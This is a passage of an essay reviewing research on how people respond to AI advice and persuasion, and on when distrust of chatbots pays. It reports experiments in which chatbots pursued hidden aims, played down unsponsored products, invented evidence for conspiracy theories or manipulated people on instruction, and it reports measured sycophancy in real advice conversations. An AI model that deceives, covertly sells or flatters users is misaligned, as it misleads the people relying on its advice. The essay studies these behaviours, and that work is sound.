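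Suppose nobody could tell the two advertisements apart, and everyone guessed with this same tendency to attribute the one they liked less to AI. The share choosing the AI advertisement would then be about 50% among those who guessed right and 67% among those who guessed wrong. This 17-point gap would appear even if nobody penalised AI, so most of the reported penalty could be an effect of how people guess. Even if the whole penalty is real, people who identified the AI advertisement were still as likely to choose it as the other one.

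Meguellati and colleagues also varied the sales technique. People clearly preferred the AI advertisements when both versions appealed to expert authority or to the product's popularity, but not when both stressed limited availability (51.5% chose the AI version). The researchers suggest that people recognise and resist urgency tactics whoever wrote the advertisement. Participants' comments support this, and "limited time" offers ranked near the bottom in Isaac and Grayson's survey. But the near-even split shows only that people liked the two urgent advertisements about equally, so it can't establish whether they resisted the urgency.

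### Following advice on health, careers and relationships

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, ran a trial that is much closer to ordinary use of AI advice than advertisements or political campaigns are. The first version, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), had 2,302 participants, representative of the UK population. Each talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

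In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. People who discussed health followed the advice more often (73.0%) than people who discussed careers (64.8%). Even among participants with very severe problems, 62% followed it.

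The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. One version emphasised safe practice, another called for concrete steps, and a third included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Only the personal details reliably increased the share of participants who followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. This suggests that people did not see the tailoring as a sales technique, which should have made them more cautious.

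The trial has since grown to 6,474 participants and three models, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下 [Yamashita], 2026), a report for the Japanese news site ITmedia. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group.

These figures are self-reported. More than half of the hobby group, who chatted about a pastime, later reported following advice, which shows how readily people say yes to such a question. The difference between the groups, 16 to 24 percentage points, is therefore a fairer measure of what the personal conversations added.

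The advice did not lastingly improve people's well-being. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, but by the follow-up the difference had gone and both groups were back where they had started. Yamashita adds that people who followed the advice reported a rise in well-being, but so did people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because one short conversation is a small intervention, and seeing a doctor about a mole may be the right decision without making anyone happier three weeks later.

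The trial is strong evidence that people will accept AI advice, but it provides little evidence of how well they tell good advice from bad. The researchers used an automated filter to remove harmful advice before participants saw it. Such advice would have been rare anyway, since they judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages in the first version to be potentially harmful. In signal detection theory terms, the trial gives an estimate of how much sound advice people accept (H) but not of how much misleading advice they accept (F), so a discerning group and a gullible one could both have produced the 75% figure.

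Another result suggests that people do consider the quality of what they read. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted moral advice from AI when it came with bad justifications. But bad reasoning is easier to notice than a hidden aim, and an adviser with a hidden aim can give excellent reasons.

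### An assistant that argued against the experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested what happens when a chatbot does have a hidden aim. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, a fictional city with worsening floods. Experts who had assessed a proposed barrier system recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then questioned an AI assistant and decided again.

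The researchers had instructed the assistant to present prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but not to disagree with the experts openly. They had not told participants about these instructions. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% now rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it.

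The experiment shows that an adviser with undisclosed instructions met little resistance, but it doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The experts gave one written assessment, while the assistant spoke last, answered questions and ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. A human official in the same position might have been as persuasive. The experiment also had no group that decided twice without the assistant, so some people may have switched because they had second thoughts about spending public money. The scenario had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the decisions became worse.

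The assistant came in four versions: plain, warm (with praise and emojis), tailored (explaining its points with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies), and both warm and tailored. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive, by about seven points on the 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have signalled an intent to persuade, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

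However, the assistant that combined both cues was about as persuasive as the plain one. If each cue had aroused suspicion, the two together should have aroused more. The researchers offer other explanations, such as that references to someone's work sounded odd in an otherwise neutral reply. They did not ask participants whether the assistant seemed to be trying to manipulate them. The cues also did not affect decisions. People with slightly more confidence in the experts still rejected the budget about as often.

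### Saying one thing and doing another

Participants in the same experiment also rated their familiarity with a list of AI terms. Those who reported more familiarity rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow its advice. They may have overrated their ability to judge its arguments, or they may have used its advice without thinking highly of the assistant. In either case, their answers about trust would have predicted their decisions poorly.

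People may not know how much they rely on chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask language models personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner, as if the models were an all-knowing authority. In public collections of 68,000 prompts, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used chatbots this way and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. A survey would have missed this reliance, because surveys depend on what people report about themselves.

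General opinion polls on AI may not show how people treat its advice. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI may be sincere but thinking of job losses, faked videos or the companies that sell it. She may still ask a chatbot about a rash and do what it suggests.

Experiments so far mostly show people relying on AI more than their stated trust or their knowledge of its aims would suggest. But a person may also say that she trusts chatbots and then ignore advice that would be difficult to act on.

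### Why knowing it is a machine arouses so little suspicion

One explanation is that people see machines as having no motives. A salesman earns a commission, while a chatbot appears to have nothing to gain from advising someone to see a doctor. This fits the image of AI as an oracle. Cheng and colleagues note that people describe AI as opaque and mysterious but also all-knowing, which makes it sound more like a source of answers than a party with interests. The lack of a perceived motive would also explain the main result of the chatbot experiment, since people could infer a motive from the intent disclosure but not from the word "AI".

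But people who saw no notice in that experiment already tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them. They lacked a reason to consider this unfair, so "no bad motives" describes their view better than "no motives". None of these studies asked people what motives they attributed to the same advice from a machine and from a person, which would be the obvious way to test the idea.

People may distrust the companies rather than the text. This would explain how someone can hold a low opinion of the AI industry and still follow a chatbot's advice, as long as nothing in the conversation reminds her of the company. It also fits the finding that participants wanted to punish the campaign once they had read its instructions. If so, when an insurer, a public health service and a private skin clinic each offer the same chatbot reply about a mole, naming the deployer should change people's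 reactions more than labelling the reply as AI. The experiments described here did not test this, and the chatbot experiment described the campaign only as "a campaign", with no reputation.

A simpler possibility is that people judge the answer on its merits. They adopted little of the badly justified moral advice, and on the whole they preferred the AI advertisements. Experience may matter too, since someone who has had many useful answers from a chatbot has reason to expect another.

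All of this evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part, so people who quit a chatbot conversation out of suspicion, or never start one, would hardly appear in it. Participants in the chatbot experiment had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, and only five of the 1,025 people who reached a notice gave up while it was on the screen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design can't show whether a disclosure keeps people from engaging at all. In daily life nobody pays people to stay, and those who suspect everything a chatbot writes can stop using it. Experiments on reliance can show that blanket suspicion is uncommon among people who are already talking to a chatbot, but not how many others stay away because of it.

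## Does persuasive AI text deserve suspicion?

People who are willing to talk to a chatbot mostly follow its advice. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the advice is misleading. A user who can't check the advice may judge it by how convincing it is. She might decide that a very convincing reply is probably a sales pitch, or that it is more often right because true claims have better evidence behind them. Experiments since 2025 support neither idea as a general rule.

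### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study of 19 language models mentioned earlier, measured both persuasion and accuracy when chatbots tried to persuade British adults on political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions after these chats with those of a control group who had no chat. An AI model with web search then rated 466,769 of the chatbots' claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a subset of claims, these ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

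Extra post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most effective method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, selected the one most likely to change the person's mind. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Personal information about the user added less than one point.

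The successful methods worked mostly by adding more checkable claims to the conversation. Some also made the claims less accurate, but persuasion and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
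| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 (average over models) | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Training it to imitate successful persuasive chats (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (open models) | +1.8 | Higher |
| Telling it to make up information (one large open model) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

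A user who knows only that a chatbot is persuasive can't tell which of these changes made it so. If the chatbot runs on a larger model, it may be more accurate as well as more persuasive. In the last row, an instruction to fabricate produced more falsehoods without changing more minds, which suggests that falsehoods aren't what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy may be a by-product. A model that has to supply 25 facts instead of 10 may run out of accurate ones.

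The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7. A large number of factual claims is therefore a reason to check some of them, but someone who rejected them all would reject more true claims than false ones. All these chatbots were trying to persuade people about politics, so the figures are weak evidence about a chatbot that answers a question about a skin mole.

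People might also distrust AI because they think it is more persuasive than any human. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and people (a standardised difference of 0.02, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small), though results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. AI has probably become more persuasive relative to people since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which the human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. But champion debaters and chatbots can both argue either side of a motion, so their skill is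 poor evidence that the side they have been given is right.

### Does truth have an advantage?

The most direct test is to have the same persuader argue for right and wrong answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading successfully. The study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

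Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%).

People accepted Claude's truthful arguments more often than its deceptive ones, but they already knew many of the answers. Signal detection theory can help separate this knowledge from any advantage of true arguments. Someone relying only on what the solo group knew would agree with 70.2% of honest messages and 29.8% of misleading ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well people tell the two apart) of about 1.06. With Claude arguing, people accepted 82.4% of honest messages and 44.9% of misleading ones, and d′ is again about 1.06. By this calculation, Claude's arguments made people more willing to accept whatever it recommended without helping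 them tell good recommendations from bad. Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers complied with Claude 88.6% of the time when it was truthful and 45.7% when it was deceptive. This gives a d′ of about 1.3, so true arguments may have had a small advantage.

Quiz takers did learn during the quiz, as their compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their compliance with its truthful ones showed no significant decline. However, after they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance on later questions was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who caught a human persuader in the same way were about as compliant afterwards as before. The lower compliance after catching Claude resembles the spillover from deceptive advertisements, although here the distrust was fair, because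 Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people rated how true statements were on a five-point scale, before and after seeing feedback from GPT-3. For news headlines, deceptive explanations appear to have changed ratings more than honest ones did, by an estimated 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

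The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the measure is biased in favour of deception because it counts the size of a change in either direction. A person who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The same experiment allows a fairer comparison between deceptive explanations and incorrect "true" or "false" labels without an explanation. The explanations misled people more than the labels alone, so fluent reasons can make a falsehood more harmful. But people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, which suggests that they noticed some bad reasoning.

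In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Their belief therefore started in the middle of the scale, with equal room to rise or fall. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

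The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against it. Participants had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so the honest chatbot had to contradict them, unlike the dishonest one, which could agree.

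The true side had the advantage on other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a chatbot later corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, hearing the case against a theory changed what people said they would post on social media far more than hearing the case for it did.

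The researchers also gave truth an advantage by simply telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case for the conspiracies then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against them still lowered belief by 11.0. Part of the reason is that it did not argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. But accurate claims can still mislead, so checking individual facts protects a user only partly. For example, a chatbot could describe real government secrets and leave the reader to infer that an invented one is real too. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the case for a conspiracy raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

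The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The others usually complied. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promoted a conspiracy, 41% of its claims were false and belief rose by 23 points. The figures were 82% and 21 points for xAI's Grok 4, and 89% and 16 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Of these three, the model with the fewest false claims was no less persuasive than the others.

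People who trusted AI more changed their minds more in both directions. In signal detection terms, trust worked like a lenient cut-off, so people accepted more true arguments and more false ones. If distrust simply has the opposite effect, it will lead people to reject more of both.

### A chatbot that sells books

A product recommendation can be harder to recognize as persuasion than a political argument, because it may contain no false statement and no obvious attempt to win anyone over. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The system promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the books it retrieved, so the promoted books were on average no better than the rest. Some participants used a search page, while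 others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

The last column of the table shows a detection score, which is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
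| Chatbot that showed promoted books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a promoted book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade tripled that figure.

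The chatbots rarely made things up to persuade shoppers. They described promoted books in superlatives and spent about 67 more words on them. But the strongest predictors of success were adding caveats to the other books or giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. A shopper who checked every sentence might have found nothing false. The models chose their own tactics, so these findings are correlations, and shoppers who were easy to persuade may have drawn out more of those tactics.

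Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot was hiding its aim. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. On average, 80% of the books they named were promoted ones, or 68% when the chatbot was hiding its aim. Some of them may have been given an especially clumsy sales pitch. Still, most shoppers seem to have missed the bias because they never asked whether the chatbot was selling something.

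The share of people who chose promoted books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also less reliable because the labelled group took part a few weeks later, in a separate study. The intent disclosure in the campaign experiment had worked much better, roughly halving the change in opinion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a "Sponsored" label identifies a product as sponsored without showing people that the chatbot's arguments are a sales pitch. People also can't tell from the label that the chatbot will play down the other products.

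After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept it still did. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That reading is generous, because most participants preferred the dollar from the start. The catalogue also consisted of popular titles, so anyone steered towards one lost little. A worse loan or an unnecessary skin scan would do much more harm, and the experiment can't show whether people would be as easy to steer towards those.

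Users who suspect a sales pitch may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in tests on twelve models, a user's short request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model. A table gives each product the same space, which would make it harder to undersell the alternatives. The paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, which this kind of user education does not cover.

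### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

Nearly all the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade people. An ordinary assistant usually has no such aim, and its best-documented bias is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging them. If someone says she is inclined to ignore a mole, a sycophantic assistant gives her reasons to ignore it.

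Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how much harm sycophancy does. They gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% expected the chats to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

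The chats instead narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. These gains are small, but they came from advice that was measurably slanted. A more sycophantic version of the AI helped less, though it still did not widen the gap compared with having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a user knows that an assistant will find three arguments for almost anything she proposes. She learns little when it does so, but a lot when it finds only one and raises two objections. Unlike blanket suspicion, this kind of discounting still lets her learn from what the assistant says. It fails when the assistant flatters her more than she is used to. People who used AI at least weekly gained more from the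 chats, which would fit with their having learned how much to discount.

The assistant in this experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. That is reassuring, but user ratings are a poor test of honesty. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that people may rate a response highly because it agrees with them, and the participants who praised the arguments for conspiracy theories seem to have done so.

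### How common is misleading advice?

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations in which people had asked its chatbot, Claude, what they should do. Another Claude model judged the conversations and found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user had pushed back against Claude's view and 9% otherwise. In tests that continued conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationships.

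Anthropic used its own model to assess its own product, and its users are not typical of everyone who asks a chatbot for advice. Sycophancy is also different from inaccuracy, since an assistant can flatter someone whose plan is sound or give wrong information without flattery.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops the model. In some conversations, the model was told to pursue a covert goal by manipulative means. In others, it had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, the researchers counted replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, a false promise or false urgency. The table compares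 their results with the other estimates.

| Chatbot and its task | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Potentially harmful messages | 0.09% |
| Claude, personal guidance in real use (Anthropic) | Sycophantic conversations | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, covert goal but told not to deceive (Akbulut and colleagues) | Replies with a manipulative cue | 8.8% |
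| Gemini 3 Pro, told to manipulate (Akbulut and colleagues) | Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% |
| Various models, political persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Inaccurate claims | 16% on average, 30% in the most persuasive set-ups |
| GPT-4o, arguing against conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Inaccurate claims | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, arguing for conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Inaccurate claims | 22.8% |

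The researchers counted different things, so the rows aren't on a single scale. The safest comparisons are between rows for the same model in the same study. Gemini's rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when it was instructed to manipulate, and GPT-4o's rate of false claims rose fivefold when it had to defend a conspiracy theory. But more cues did not reliably increase influence. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion between conversations with and without instructions to manipulate.

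Judging by the available figures, ordinary assistants rarely give seriously harmful advice but flatter people fairly often, especially about relationships. Campaign and sales bots mislead people considerably more often, and they can do so by leaving things out, which a count of false claims will miss. The studies don't report what share of chatbots in public use have hidden instructions to sell or campaign, so we can't calculate how often chatbot advice as a whole is misleading.

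## When does it pay to distrust everything?

A simple model can show what share of chatbot advice would have to be misleading before ignoring all of it became the best policy. That share depends on how much good advice helps, how much bad advice harms and how well the user can tell them apart.

### Following everything, ignoring everything and checking

Suppose a share h of the advice a person gets is honest and the rest is misleading. Following honest advice gains her B on average, which already allows for honest mistakes. Following misleading advice loses her L, and ignoring advice leaves her at zero. If she follows everything, her average result per piece of advice is:

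hB − (1 − h)L

Following all advice beats ignoring all of it when h, the share of advice that is honest, is greater than L/(B + L), where B is the gain from following good advice and L is the loss from following bad advice. If the loss is three times the gain (B = 1, L = 3), more than 75% of the advice must be honest.

She may also be able to check the advice. Suppose 80% of honest advice and 30% of misleading advice pass her check, and she follows whatever passes. Her average result is then 0.8hB − 0.3(1 − h)L.

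| Share of advice that is honest | Follow everything | Ignore everything | Follow what passes the check | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 | Follow everything |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.63 | Check |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | Check |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | Check |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0 | −0.05 | Ignore everything |

When 90% of advice is honest, a hundred pieces include 90 honest ones, which gain her 90, and 10 misleading ones, which lose her 30. The check makes her miss 18 honest pieces, losing her 18, but saves her from 7 misleading ones, which would have lost her 21. She comes out ahead by 3, or 0.03 per piece, so the check is not worth making if the time and effort it takes outweigh that gain.

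When 60% of advice is honest, following everything leads to a large loss, because 40 bad pieces lose 120 and 60 good ones gain only 60. Ignoring everything avoids that loss, but the check does better because she follows 48 good pieces and only 12 bad ones. At 50%, she follows 40 good pieces and 15 bad ones, and loses slightly more from the bad ones than she gains from the good ones. With these stakes, the check is the best of the three policies when between about 53% and 91% of advice is honest.

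Even at 50%, making the same check stricter is better for her than ignoring everything. If she accepted only 45% of honest advice and 7% of misleading advice, her d′ (the measure of discernment) would be about the same as before, and she would gain 0.12 per item. Rejecting everything is the best policy only if she can hardly tell good advice from bad, or if the burden of checking outweighs its benefit. If she accepted 80% of both kinds, she would get 80% of the result of following everything, so either following everything or ignoring everything would always be at least as good.

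The quiz takers who faced Claude's arguments were in between. They accepted 82% of its honest recommendations and 45% of its misleading ones. With the stakes used here, people who accepted advice at those rates would do better than people who ignored it all only if at least 62% of the advice were honest.

### The stakes differ from one answer to the next

The threshold of 75% comes from assuming that bad advice does three times as much harm as good advice does good. For the woman with the changing mole, following advice to see a doctor may save her life, at the risk of a wasted morning. If the gain is 50 times the loss, she should follow the advice even when only 2% of such advice is honest. But if the same chatbot had told her that the mole was harmless, the stakes would be reversed, and she would need to be about 98% sure it was honest before relying on it. A user who distrusts chatbots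 can therefore still be right to act on their warnings while doubting their reassurance.

The share of honest advice also varies between subjects and deployers, so relying on the average can lead a user to ignore good advice. Suppose half of a user's questions go to chatbots that are honest 95% of the time and half to chatbots that are honest 45% of the time. The average is 70%, below the threshold of 75%, so a user who treated all the chatbots alike would ignore them all and gain nothing, while one who followed only the first group would gain an average of 0.40 per question.

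The payoff from ignoring advice is rarely exactly zero, because people do something else instead. If the woman would otherwise ask a pharmacist, the chatbot's advice has to be better than the pharmacist's to be worth following. If she would otherwise do nothing about the mole, the advice can be much less reliable and still be worth following.

### What a biased message is worth

The model treats advice as something to follow or ignore, but a distrustful person may go further and take the advice as a sign that the opposite is true. By Bayes' rule, this makes sense only if the following ratio is below 1:

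P(message | claim is true) / P(message | claim is false)

Suppose the private skin clinic's chatbot recommends a scan to everyone who mentions a mole. The recommendation is equally likely whether or not the person needs a scan, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the recommendation is not evidence either way. If the woman thought there was a 20% chance that she needed a scan, she should still think so after reading it. She should lower her estimate only if she has reason to believe that the clinic recommends scans more often to people who don't need them than to people who do.

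*The Bottom Line*, an essay on reasoning, illustrates this with a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. If an arguer works for whichever box's owner pays more, their conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. An honest inquirer's conclusion depends instead on the signs on the boxes.

Usually the user doesn't know which kind of adviser she has. Suppose an honest chatbot recommends a scan to 90% of people who need one and 10% of people who don't, while a selling chatbot recommends it to everyone. If she knows the chatbot is honest, its recommendation should raise her estimate of the chance that she needs the scan from 20% to 69%. If she thinks it equally likely to be honest or selling, her estimate should rise to 30%. The more she suspects that it is selling, the smaller the rise should be, but this suspicion should never push her estimate below 20%.

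*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that many false claims are harder to argue convincingly than true ones, so even a hired arguer's convincing case deserves some weight. How much it deserves depends on the skill of both the arguer and the listener. The quiz and conspiracy experiments suggest that it may deserve little when the arguer is a capable chatbot and the listener goes by how convincing it sounds.

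A biased adviser can also say only true things while leaving others out. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes an arguer who may not lie but may withhold facts. He tells a buyer that a box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but the buyer also has to consider which signs the arguer has not mentioned.

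What an adviser leaves out can sometimes make a message count against its own claim. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) mathematically models a listener who suspects that the speaker has an agenda. A speaker who badly wants to persuade would show strong evidence if there were any, so a weak argument suggests there is none. Suppose a clinic would have a good trial to cite 80% of the time if its scan worked and 10% of the time if it didn't. If its chatbot can offer only "many customers feel reassured", someone who gave the scan a 50% chance of working should lower that to about 18%. The general rule, from Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma*, is to ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than one would have expected. This doesn't justify blanket suspicion, because the listener has to read the argument and judge how good it is.

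People seem able to reason in roughly this way when they know an adviser's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research by Oktar and colleagues in which an optimal Bayesian model best described how people discounted motivated advice. Chatbot users often don't know the motives behind the advice they get.

A claim that the user can check herself keeps its value no matter who makes it. If a chatbot tells the woman that the national guidelines list a change in shape as a reason to see a doctor, she can look them up. Her belief then depends on the guidelines, not on the chatbot's honesty. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) note in *Epistemic Vigilance* that some statements, such as logical proofs, are believable even from an untrustworthy source. They give the example of someone who says in French that he can say a few words in French.

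They also explain how an argument can persuade a listener who doubts the speaker. In their example, Andy thinks his friend Steve has no girlfriend. Barbara disagrees, but instead of asking Andy to take her word for it, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and he can judge what they imply. An adviser whom people distrust can do the same by building its case on things they already know or can look up. But people may check every fact they are given and still miss the ones the adviser left out.

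### The case for refusing to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander makes a serious case for general caution toward arguments that listeners can't check. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again.

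Reading other cranks led him to stop believing Velikovsky. Several were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what archaeology professors believed. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument against their views, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

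Alexander defends this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, and people should keep their earlier opinion. In the model, this is the case where the check passes both kinds of advice equally often. He thinks most people should be wary of unfamiliar arguments, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He also sees a drawback, since only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

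The essay supports much less than blanket suspicion. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most matters and makes an exception for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". When he stops listening to arguments, he can still rely on the archaeologists, so his policy only works for someone with a reliable source to fall back on. It also gives the woman no reason to close the chat, because the chatbot advised her to see a doctor, as the experts would. It would protect her from a chatbot that argued brilliantly for treating the mole with a herbal paste.

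### Vigilance, and how well it works

Sperber and colleagues call the ability to guard against misinformation epistemic vigilance, and they describe it as the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can walk close to strangers without fear because they loosely watch where everyone is going and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

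Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A good informant has to be both competent and well-meaning, and either can depend on the subject. You may trust Joan about Japanese prints, they write, but less when she is selling one. The rest concerns the content, which people compare with what they already believe. If Lucy says that Gil is 22 and you thought he was a doctor, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that he is a doctor.

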